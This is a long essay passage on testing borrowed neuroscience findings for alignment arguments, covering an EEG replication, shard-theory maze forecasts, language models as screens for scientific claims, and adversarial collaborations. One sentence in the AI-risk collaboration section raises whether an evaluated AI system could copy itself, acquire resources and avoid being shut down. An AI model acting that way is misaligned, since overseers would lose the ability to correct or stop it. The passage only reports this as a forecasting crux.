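In 2002 Holroyd and Coles proposed that the brain's reward prediction errors can be detected with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. About a quarter of a second after people learn the outcome of a gamble, the voltage towards the front of the head is lower if they failed to win than if they won. Researchers call this difference the feedback-related negativity (FRN). Holroyd and Coles attributed it to dopamine signals reaching the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. If they were right, the FRN should be larger when the outcome is more surprising.

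*Brain potentials associated with expected and unexpected good and bad outcomes* (Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues, 2005) tested this with a guessing game. Participants learned how many of four doors hid a ten-cent prize (one, two or three), then picked a door. The FRN was about the same size whatever the odds. A later wave, the P300, was larger when the outcome was more surprising but did not seem to depend on whether the person had won. These results suggested that the brain registers whether an outcome is good before it registers how surprising it is. This did not fit Holroyd's own theory.

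That experiment had 17 participants. #EEGManyLabs, a project that repeats influential EEG studies, ran it again with 370 people in 13 laboratories. Paul, Angus and colleagues (2025), including Hajcak, published the results in a registered report, *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing*. They had registered the prediction that the original findings would hold, including that the FRN does not vary with the odds.

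| Question | 2005 experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Does the FRN depend on how surprising the outcome is? | No effect found | Yes |
| Does the P300 depend on how surprising the outcome is? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the P300 depend on whether the person won? | No effect found | Yes |
| People in the main analyses | 17 | 307 for the FRN, 360 for the P300 |

The FRN averaged 9.65 microvolts for surprising outcomes and 7.58 for expected ones. It was larger for surprising outcomes in all 13 laboratories, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. Someone who counted only significant results would have concluded that the theory failed in nine laboratories, although the pooled data clearly supported it. Paul and colleagues estimate that a study with 17 participants had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the 2005 study most likely missed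 a real effect.

The replication found that the FRN reflected surprise even in the guessing game. The original team had reasonably explained its own result by suggesting that this might happen only when people can learn by trial and error, and a guessing game gives them nothing to learn. Later studies seemed to support this, since researchers often found the effect in learning tasks and rarely in guessing tasks. Small samples probably explain much of that pattern, though the effect may still be somewhat larger when people can learn.

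The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a newsletter on null results and replications, describes the outcome as "effectively confirming Holroyd's theory". Paul and colleagues are more cautious and say their findings "only partially replicate" the original study. When they looked at wins and failures separately, surprise increased the response to a win by 1.25 microvolts but did not significantly change the response to a failure. The evidence for a signal is therefore stronger for outcomes that are better than expected than for outcomes that are worse.

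Even this depends on a change to the registered plan. The plan defined the FRN as the largest dip between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the outcome. In about 30 per cent of cases, this picked out a dip that came after the P300, which is too late to be the FRN. Paul and colleagues shortened the window and reported results for both windows. The overall effect of surprise appeared either way, but the difference between wins and failures was not significant with the original window. Readers can take this into account because the plan was public, whereas an unregistered paper could have reported only the results from the shorter window.

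An alignment researcher who stopped citing human prediction-error signals because of the 2005 paper would have stopped too early. The replication makes it more plausible that people have such signals. It can't show that the signals come from dopamine neurons, which EEG does not record, or that the brain uses the signals to learn, since there was nothing to learn in the game.

### Forecasts about a mouse in a maze

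Shard theorists have registered predictions about an AI system. In early 2023 one of them, Alex Turner (screen name TurnTrout), asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to forecast what his team had found inside a small neural network. The team had written down its own predictions as it went along.

Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train the network to move a simulated mouse through mazes to find cheese, which they always placed in a five-by-five area at the top right. Turner's team then put the cheese elsewhere. Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, and sometimes it went to the top right corner. If shard theory is right, such a network should have several context-dependent shards rather than one goal.

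Turner asked readers for the probability that the network had a single goal it planned towards, several goals that depended on context, or "something else weirder". Four of the readers who replied in public gave these answers:

| Reader | Single goal | Several context-dependent goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
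| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that the network had not learned a single goal, which counts against reader D. Choosing between the other three readers is harder. The team had expected to find one goal for cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. Shortly before publishing, they decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals were "richer" than those two. Readers A and C could reasonably count this as weirder.

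Some questions were about what the team would conclude, so the answers were up to people who hoped shard theory was right. For one of these, Reader A wrote "conclude what you want%" instead of giving a number. Questions that an outsider could settle from the data would have avoided this problem.

The team's clearest success was Turner's prediction, based on shard theory, that the mouse's behaviour would depend partly on how close the cheese looked on the screen. If the mouse simply maximised reward and valued later reward less, the number of steps to the cheese should matter, but not how close it looked with a wall in between. Turner proposed an experiment to check this before the project began. The team fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. The model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3 per cent of the test mazes, compared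 with 69.1 per cent for always guessing that it would. Apparent distance seemed to matter even after the model took the number of steps into account.

A month later, Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, looked at the statistics again in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). The two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Leaving out either one reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out apparent distance made no difference. Grietzer concluded that the evidence for an effect of apparent distance was weak, and Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result.

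The prediction was not a strong test of shard theory, because more than one theory predicts the result, as with the 1997 dopamine recordings. One reader expected apparent distance to matter because the network's layers each process small neighbouring patches of an image, which would make "go to nearby cheese" an easy rule to learn. This reader had already discussed some results with the team, and said so, but the reasoning doesn't depend on shard theory.

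The team registered no prediction for their most striking discovery. They could often draw the mouse to a spot they chose by fixing just one of the tens of thousands of numbers inside the network. Turner had suspected this would work but, "in a fit of passion", tried it before recording a forecast. The method was reliable for spots towards the top right and less so elsewhere.

Turner recorded a forecast about language models. The team had found that they could make the mouse mostly ignore cheese by subtracting a fixed set of numbers from the maze network's internal activity. Turner gave a 60 per cent chance that a similar edit could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35 per cent when some related edits failed on the maze network, then raised it to 65 per cent after further results. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude with its internal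 activity altered so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and Turner claimed credit for foreseeing the importance of such methods. The dated forecast supports his claim, but it concerns how easily people can edit a network, and a network might be easy to edit however it acquired its values.

Turner promised to review all the predictions in a later post, but no such review seems to have appeared. Without one, readers tend to hear about the forecasts that went well. One commenter suggested writing down what each underlying assumption implies if true and if false. Otherwise, a forecaster who gets something wrong can blame whichever assumption they care about least.

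All of this concerns one maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A commenter on Grietzer's post thought the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable systems, and predicted that better maze-solvers would look more like planners with a single goal. The overview *Shard Theory* expresses less confidence about language models than about networks trained by reinforcement learning. The maze results are now mainly of historical interest, and a registered test on a current language model would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the theory.

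### Language models as a first screen

Registering a prediction takes little time, but the experiment may take years. Researchers can get a language model's assessment of a borrowed finding within seconds, and some evidence suggests that it is useful. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test in which neuroscientists and language models try to tell a study's original abstract from a version with altered results. The models did better than the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. Models and experts were both right more often when they were more confident.

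*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes how this works. The abstracts come from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and cover five areas of the field, from cells to behaviour. Nobody asks the model which version is true. The testers instead measure how surprising it finds each text, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. In one example, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, so the model assigned each word or fragment a typical probability of 69 per cent in the original (1/1.459) and 46 per cent in the altered version. The text with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the size of the gap is used as the measure of its confidence.

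In the same study, models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well. The study concludes that language models are general pattern learners whose success doesn't depend on reading as people do. A model used for screening could therefore favour claims that resemble what neuroscience papers usually report, whether or not they are true. It may rate a false finding as likely if hundreds of papers repeat it. Literature audits can make the same mistake, so a model's approval adds little to an audit that found many supportive citations.

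More recent tests in other sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, regardless of how confident they were. Human experts' accuracy rose with how predictable they considered an outcome, from about 5 per cent for those they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80 per cent for those they considered most predictable.

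*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hypotheses about drug effects, gene editing and human genetics. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. If 30 per cent of hypotheses are true, a forecaster who knows nothing else and always says 30 per cent will score 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Without special training, even frontier models did about as well as this kind of forecaster.

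These results suggest that success at choosing between two finished abstracts may not carry over to judging a bare claim, which is how most borrowed findings appear. They don't contradict BrainBench, because none of the three domains is the neuroscience of reward.

A mediocre screen can still help someone decide what to check first. Suppose an essay collection relies on 100 findings, of which 20 are false, and a model flags 70 per cent of the false ones and 30 per cent of the true ones. Of the 38 findings it flags, 14 (37 per cent) will be false. Of the 62 it passes, six (10 per cent) will be false. An auditor with time to check 38 findings would probably catch more false ones by checking those flagged than by choosing at random, but would be wrong to treat the other 62 as sound. Before relying on such a screen, the auditor could test it on replications published after the model's training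 ended.

Models may also help forecast results in AI research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on language-processing benchmarks. The small models matched or beat frontier models, but the study covered only that field and did not show how much the forecasts would help researchers choose projects.

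### A registration written out

Suppose an author argues that people come to care about the right things partly because the brain reacts more strongly to mistakes that matter, and concludes that developers should train AI systems with penalties that grow with the stakes. The premise about the brain rests partly on another 2005 paper led by Hajcak, which studied the error-related negativity, a brain wave that appears within a tenth of a second of a person's own mistake. The wave was larger when more money was at stake, and also when someone was evaluating the participant.

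#EEGManyLabs has planned a replication of this paper too. *Revisiting the link between error significance and the error-related negativity* sets a minimum of 126 participants for each of the two experiments. If the results are not yet public, the author could register the following:

> The claim is that the human brain reacts more strongly to a mistake when more depends on it. It will be tested against the forthcoming pooled results of both experiments in the #EEGManyLabs replication. An effect counts as found if the main registered analysis is statistically significant in the original direction. A null result counts even if the author later decides that the reward was too small or the evaluation too mild. This registration is void if the results were public before its date.

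| Outcome | Probability | What the author will do |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects found | 45% | Keep the claim, and report the new effect sizes |
| Only the money effect found | 25% | Limit the claim to money, and retract the statement about social evaluation |
| Only the evaluation effect found | 10% | Limit the claim to social evaluation, and retract its use to support reward-based penalties |
| Neither effect found | 20% | Retract the claim, and put a correction at the top of the essay |

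These probabilities are only an example, but the author should be able to give reasons for them. In the replication of the guessing game, the effect of surprise on the P300 was half its original size, which is a reason to expect that a positive finding will replicate in a large sample, but with a smaller effect. A forecast with several outcomes can be scored by adding up the squared differences across all of them, and a lower score is better. If both effects appear, the author scores 0.42, compared with 0.75 for someone who gave every outcome 25 per cent.

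The registration covers only the brain, but the advice to developers also assumes that the result carries over to AI systems. That assumption needs its own prediction. For example, the author might propose training two copies of a language model to answer medical questions. One copy would receive the same penalty for every wrong answer, and the other would receive the same penalty on average but a larger one for errors that could harm a patient. The author could give a 65 per cent chance that the second copy will make fewer harmful errors in a branch of medicine left out of both copies' training.

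If the prediction about the model fails, the author should withdraw the advice even if the brain finding replicates. If the prediction succeeds but the brain finding doesn't replicate, the author can keep the advice but should drop the neuroscience. If both succeed, the author still can't credit the neuroscience for the idea's success, because a machine-learning researcher who had never heard of the error-related negativity might have made the same prediction.

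## Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories each derive their own theory's predictions before anyone collects the data. A researcher who registers a prediction alone also has to decide what the rival theory predicts, and its supporters may dispute how that prediction was derived once the results are in, as defenders of TD learning did after the 2022 dopamine experiments.

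### Kahneman, Hertwig and the bank teller

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote the original protocol for adversarial collaboration, hoping the method would replace the usual critiques, replies and rejoinders. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman applied it to a dispute between Kahneman and Hertwig, with Mellers as arbiter. They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later credited Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with an earlier, similar collaboration.

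The dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. One group of people estimates how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and another group estimates how many are bank tellers and feminists. The second group's average estimate is often higher, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman explained this "conjunction effect" by saying that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

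Hertwig suspected that the ambiguity of "and" caused the effect. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either a friend or a colleague. A participant who reads "bank tellers and feminists" the same way is right to give a higher number for it than for "bank tellers". Hertwig therefore proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out that reading, and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Both expected it to vanish with a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists".

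Mellers ran three experiments. They differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, each participant had to judge as well.

| Average estimate per 100 women like Linda | One other category | No other category | Five other categories, all ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
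| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

The experiment with one other category supported Kahneman on the disputed wording, although both men were wrong about "who are". Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and the effect disappeared for both of his wordings. Kahneman called this "a complete surprise". He suspected that people reason more carefully about a single item when they have nothing to compare it with. He therefore proposed adding five categories, and the effect came back.

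Neither man had predicted that the other categories would matter. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override judgement by resemblance. They still disagreed about the explanation and wrote separate comments. About twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reported a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, whose results were closer to Kahneman's view.

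### The protocol

With small changes for larger projects, the method has five steps:

1. The rivals agree on the point in dispute, and may choose an arbiter they both trust.
2. Each side derives a prediction from its own theory. The predictions must conflict.
3. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these statements.
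4. The arbiter, or laboratories with no stake in the outcome, collect and control the data.
5. Everyone publishes one paper, with separate comments on whatever they still dispute.

The record in step 3 prevents later arguments about who said what. It also exposes weak tests early, because if neither side can name a result that would count against its view, there is little point in running the experiment.

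Mellers and colleagues also advise the parties to accept beforehand that their first study will be inconclusive, and to allow each side to propose one more. They recommend setting deadlines, since delay "is likely to breed discord". The arbiter should limit the length of each side's comments, and may publish with only one of the rivals if the other stops cooperating.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

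In 2018 Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, and colleagues began planning a much larger adversarial collaboration. They called themselves the Cogitate Consortium and chose to test two leading theories of how the brain produces conscious experience.

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory, according to which a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it to many other regions. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears.

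Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from features they take every experience to have, such as being unified, and working out what kind of physical system could have them. They concluded that the parts of such a system must affect one another in a way that cannot be reduced to the separate effects of each part. A quantity called phi measures how far a system has this property. IIT's proponents expect the part of the brain with the highest phi to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

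The proponents of both theories endorsed the plan that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out. It contained two experiments and five pairs of opposed predictions. Six laboratories with no commitment to either theory would collect the data, using three methods:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow. It shows fairly precisely where activity occurs but is too slow to pick up a brief burst.
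- Magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, can follow activity from one millisecond to the next. The laboratories recorded EEG at the same time.
- Electrodes inside the brain are both fast and precise. The volunteers were people with epilepsy whose surgeons had already implanted electrodes for medical reasons.

Two laboratories would use each of the three methods, and the consortium would check its analyses on the second half of the data. Each method's recordings came from a different group of people.

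The first experiment showed people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when one of a few target pictures appeared. The analyses concentrated on the other pictures, because much of the brain activity in a typical consciousness experiment comes from deciding and reporting what one saw. Activity that belongs to the experience itself should occur even when the picture has nothing to do with the task.

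Before the experiment, the consortium drew a chart that matched possible results to verdicts. Green boxes marked successes and red boxes marked failures. Yellow boxes marked negative results that might only reflect limits of the equipment or analysis, and so would challenge a theory without refuting it.

*Nature* published the results in April 2025. According to Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 256 people took part. Three of the five pairs of predictions came out as follows:

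| Question | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Prefrontal cortex as well as sensory regions | Mainly the back of the cortex | Visual regions and part of the frontal cortex, but prefrontal cortex lacked some details |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | A burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, and the second prefrontal burst was generally missing |
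| Which regions synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex with regions specialised for faces or objects | Those specialised regions with early visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts | Frontal with early visual areas, but no lasting synchronisation within the back of the cortex |

Each theory got some predictions right but failed one that its proponents had called core. For workspace theory, the main failure was the absence of the predicted burst of prefrontal activity when a picture vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive equipment can't explain this, because other regions responded clearly when the picture vanished and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared.

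IIT's main failure was that the lasting synchronisation it predicted was not found. This matters because the theory identifies an experience with the way the parts of a network affect one another. The result may be easier to explain away, since surgeons place electrodes where patients need them and may miss the places where the theory predicts synchronisation.

The consortium did not declare a winner. It could not use pictures that everyone noticed to test its prediction about activity before a stimulus. That test needs the second experiment, which distracts people so that they miss some stimuli and notice others of equal strength. Radboud University, a participating institution, announced in 2025 that the consortium was analysing this experiment and releasing its data to other researchers.

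### How the two camps and their critics responded

Nobody in either camp seems to have abandoned a theory. Workspace theorists published their own reading of the data. Christof Koch, a proponent of IIT, did concede a related bet in 2023. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts that he had wagered with the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would locate consciousness in the brain by then. Losing the bet did not require him to give up IIT.

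The fiercest dispute involved people outside the collaboration. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in July 2023. He objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He posted his review online and then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience. The signatories pointed out that IIT implies even plants might be slightly conscious, and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims.

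Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The two sides were still arguing in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. According to Scientific American, Koch thinks the Cogitate results prompted the letter, while Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, attributes the quarrel to the state of a field in which "everyone has their own theory".

The complaint about fundamental claims is more useful to someone who wants to borrow a finding than the word "pseudoscience", which attracted most of the attention. Cogitate tested where and when certain activity occurs in the human cortex. Melloni and colleagues themselves call IIT's emphasis on the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction", because it relies on estimates of where phi is highest, and nobody can yet calculate phi for a whole brain. An author who cites IIT to argue that a computer chip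 could be conscious relies on the claim that consciousness is integrated information. The successful and failed predictions reported in *Nature* provide little evidence about that claim.

Joel Snyder, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, raised a different objection, telling The New York Times that other theories could have led to the same predictions. A 2021 survey had counted 29 theories of consciousness, so a result that favours one of these two over the other may be weak evidence about which of the 29 is right. The failed predictions also count against some other theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience.

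*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes a sister project with planned experiments on monkeys and mice, again with proponents of both theories taking part. The paper contains no results.

### Why one result rarely ends a dispute

People who start far apart can remain far apart after interpreting the same result in the same way. Suppose supporters of a theory give it a probability of 0.9 and sceptics give it 0.2. They run an experiment together and the theory's prediction fails. Both sides agree that the failure was six times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. This number is the likelihood ratio, and each side divides its odds by it:

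Supporters: 0.9/0.1 = 9, and 9/6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6

Sceptics: 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.25/6 ≈ 0.042, which is a probability of about 0.04

Supporters still think the theory is more likely true than false. They are not being stubborn, because their starting point and the evidence together imply a probability of 0.6. A second independent failure of the same strength would lower it to 0.2, where the sceptics began, and a third to 0.04.

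The same experiment may matter more to an undecided reader. Someone who started by giving the theory a probability of 0.7 would lower it to 0.28, and would now think the theory improbable. Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for from such a collaboration "is that other people may change their minds". This calculation supports his view, and most alignment researchers are among these other people.

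The calculation changes if the camps disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose the sceptics still use 6, but the supporters decide the experiment was a poor test and use 1.8.

| Probability that the theory is true | Before | Both sides use 6 | Supporters use 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Sceptics | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gap between them | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Both camps have lowered their estimates, but they are now further apart than before they collaborated. Rivals who want to avoid this should agree on the ratio, or at least state their own, before they know which side the result will favour.

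### The retreat to auxiliary assumptions

Critics of adversarial collaboration say that a theory's proponents can always explain away a failed prediction. A theory predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions about the equipment, the participants and the task, so its proponents can blame one of those instead.

In the Cogitate protocol, workspace theory predicted a second burst when a picture vanished "if this offset is consciously detected". The burst did not occur. A workspace theorist can now say that participants were busy looking for targets and didn't notice exactly when the other pictures vanished. According to Gibbons and colleagues, workspace theory makes no strong prediction about this moment in the animal experiments. That may be reasonable for a different task, but it means the prediction that failed in people will not be tested the same way in animals.

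The excuse may be correct. Strong responses elsewhere in the brain show that the equipment worked, but they don't show that people were conscious of the picture disappearing. The researchers could ask them, but that would make reporting part of the task, which the experiment was designed to avoid.

Bayes' rule can separate a fair use of an auxiliary assumption from an unfair one. Suppose the supporters said before the experiment that they were 95 per cent sure people would notice the pictures vanish. If the theory is true and people notice, the burst has a 10 per cent chance of being missing. If people don't notice, or if the theory is false, the chance is 90 per cent. The probability of a missing burst if the theory is true is therefore

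0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.14 ≈ 6.4. The supporters should fall from 0.9 to about 0.58.

They should also become less sure of the assumption. If the theory is true, the probability that people noticed is now 0.095/0.14, or 68 per cent. Some retreat is therefore rational, and a critic who forbids it is asking too much. But the supporters would be using the failed prediction as grounds for discounting it if they decided, after seeing the result, that the chance of people noticing had only ever been 50 per cent, and put that figure into the formula. The probability of a missing burst would then rise to 0.5, the ratio would fall to 1.8, and they could stay at 0.83.

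Registering a probability for each auxiliary assumption would expose this move. Cogitate addressed the problem in part by using yellow boxes to list in advance which failures might be the fault of the methods, but it did not state how likely those faults were.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose approach the consortium adopted, offers another reply to the critics. He held that scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these succeed. After the Linda experiment surprised him, Kahneman did what Lakatos asked for. He admitted that he had made up his explanation afterwards, then derived a test from it that Hertwig or anyone else could run. If people avoid the error by thinking carefully about a single item, the error should return when they have to do something else at the same time.

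### Smaller collaborations

Adversarial collaborators don't always need to collect new data. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income and then levels off. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers jointly reanalysed Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being*. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and kept rising with income among happier people.

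They also explained why the earlier studies had disagreed. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. If almost everyone above a certain income says yes to a question about being happy, the share saying yes can hardly rise, even if people become happier. The questions could still detect unhappiness, so the levelling off was real for unhappy people. Killingsworth had used a finer scale but looked only at the average, which hid the difference between happy and unhappy people.

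This dispute was unusually easy to settle because the rivals were describing a pattern in data they could both examine, and each had found part of it. Reanalysis is less likely to help when a theory predicts data that don't exist yet.

Predictions about the long-term effects of AI have that problem in an extreme form. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might cause a catastrophe for humanity. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, calls the two groups "concerned" and "skeptical". The concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

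Neither group moved much towards the other. The groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200 (0.25 against 0.0012), so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of danger would raise the sceptics' estimate only to about 0.7 per cent. The failure to converge is therefore not a sign that the participants argued badly.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether an organisation that evaluates AI systems would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. They agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would have severe effects, such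 as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when such harm might come and what form it would take.

The Forecasting Research Institute started the project to understand why experts and forecasters had disagreed in an earlier tournament, and it made some progress. But the participants had no experiment to run, so they could not test their predictions during the project.

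Language models may make it easier to find a disagreement that an experiment can test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps over whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they do so more when the group is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted the competing claims from the two camps' work and suggested experiments. Researchers improved the suggestions and ran two preregistered studies. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was a minority in their own community. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the convergence may have come more from the clear question than from the use of AI.

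### A collaboration on dopamine

Uchida's and Namboodiri's laboratories disagree about whether dopamine signals a TD error, and both have models that anyone can run as computer code. They don't appear to have announced a joint project. An alignment researcher who wanted one would first need an argument that depends on the answer, such as this:

> People acquire their likes and dislikes by TD learning. Engineers already have TD algorithms. So engineers already have the learning rule they need to build a system that acquires likes and dislikes as people do.

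If the brain uses ANCCR's backward search for causes instead, the engineers have the wrong rule. The premise is critical here.

The main obstacle is that TD learning comes in many versions, so each laboratory could submit a single program with every setting fixed. Both programs would first have to reproduce two existing results. One is the growing dopamine response to sugar in mice that have never had any, which is hard to explain with TD learning. The other is the difference between announced and unannounced water, which ANCCR failed to reproduce. A laboratory that couldn't write such a program would say so in the joint paper. This stage would require no new animals and might be the most informative part of the project.

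Both programs would then predict the results of an experiment that neither laboratory had run. For example, half the mice could drink sugar solution in their home cages for a week, while the other half never tasted it. All the mice would then receive drops of the solution at random times in an unfamiliar apparatus. If the dopamine response depends on how often a mouse has tasted sugar anywhere, the experienced mice should start with a large response. If it depends on learning about the apparatus, both groups should start with a small one.

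An outsider can't say with confidence which theory predicts which result, because that depends on whether ANCCR counts sugar from another place and whether TD learning treats the home cage and the apparatus as separate states. The laboratories would have to settle both questions in their code before seeing the data. Each would also state how likely it thought its program was to fail even if its theory was true.

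Two other laboratories would run the experiment without knowing which program had made which prediction. They should use more mice than the contingency experiment did. An arbiter would compare the programs' predictions with the data, and both camps would comment in the published paper. The alignment researcher could register a response to each outcome:

| Outcome | What the alignment researcher does |
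|---|---|
| TD program predicts clearly better | Keep the premise, but limit it to mice learning about sugar |
| ANCCR program predicts clearly better | Withdraw the claim that engineers already have the right rule |
| Both predict well | Stop relying on the premise until an experiment separates the theories |
| Both predict badly | Claim only that animals learn from reward, without naming an algorithm |

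Even a clear success for the TD program in thirsty mice would be far from explaining what people care about. The laboratories could narrow that gap slightly by adding a stage in which a tone comes before the sugar for some weeks and then the sugar stops. If the mice keep working to hear the tone long after it has stopped predicting sugar, they have acquired something closer to a lasting preference, and the researchers could check whether either program had predicted this result.

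## How neuroeconomics answered doubts about its brain evidence

Neuroeconomists use brain measurements to study how people make decisions. Like alignment researchers, they borrow findings from neuroscience, and they have met two kinds of doubt. Many economists thought that findings about the brain, even if correct, had no bearing on economic questions. Other critics accepted that the brain might matter but questioned what the experiments had shown.

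### The dispute over relevance

In 1871 the economist William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly. Since the 1940s economists have done without such measurements by inferring what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. It requires only that choices be consistent, so someone who chooses tea over coffee on Monday should not choose coffee over tea on Tuesday. Economists say that a consistent person acts as if she were maximising utility, a number that is higher for the options she prefers, but they don't claim that her brain computes this number.

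Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) argued in *Neuroeconomics* that brain research had proved Jevons wrong and that economists should use it. They described a cautious way to do so and a radical one. The cautious way is to add variables to existing models. For example, research on addiction suggests that taking a drug reduces the pleasure people later get from other things, and that reminders of the drug trigger craving. An economist can add both effects to a standard model of demand.

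The radical way is to ask what economics would look like if its founders had known what neuroscientists know now. Standard models describe a person who has thought about a decision until further thought would change nothing. Camerer and colleagues pointed out that much of the brain works automatically, with little or no awareness, and that emotions strongly influence behaviour. They thought a theory based on these facts would need new concepts.

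Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer answered in the paper *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Caplin and Dean's *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* summarises their argument that economics and neuroscience use the same words for different things. Economists use "risk aversion" to mean a pattern in how people choose between gambles, while neuroscientists use it for a broader idea connected with fear and the amygdala, a region deep in the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer also argued that economic models make no predictions about brain activity, so brain measurements can neither support nor refute the models.

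Arguments about AI are open to the same objection. A theory of how training changes a language model predicts nothing about dopamine, so dopamine recordings can count for or against the theory only if a further premise, the transfer step, connects them to it.

### Bernheim's demand for a question

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, took a position between the two camps. He wrote a person's choice as

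y = f(x, ω)

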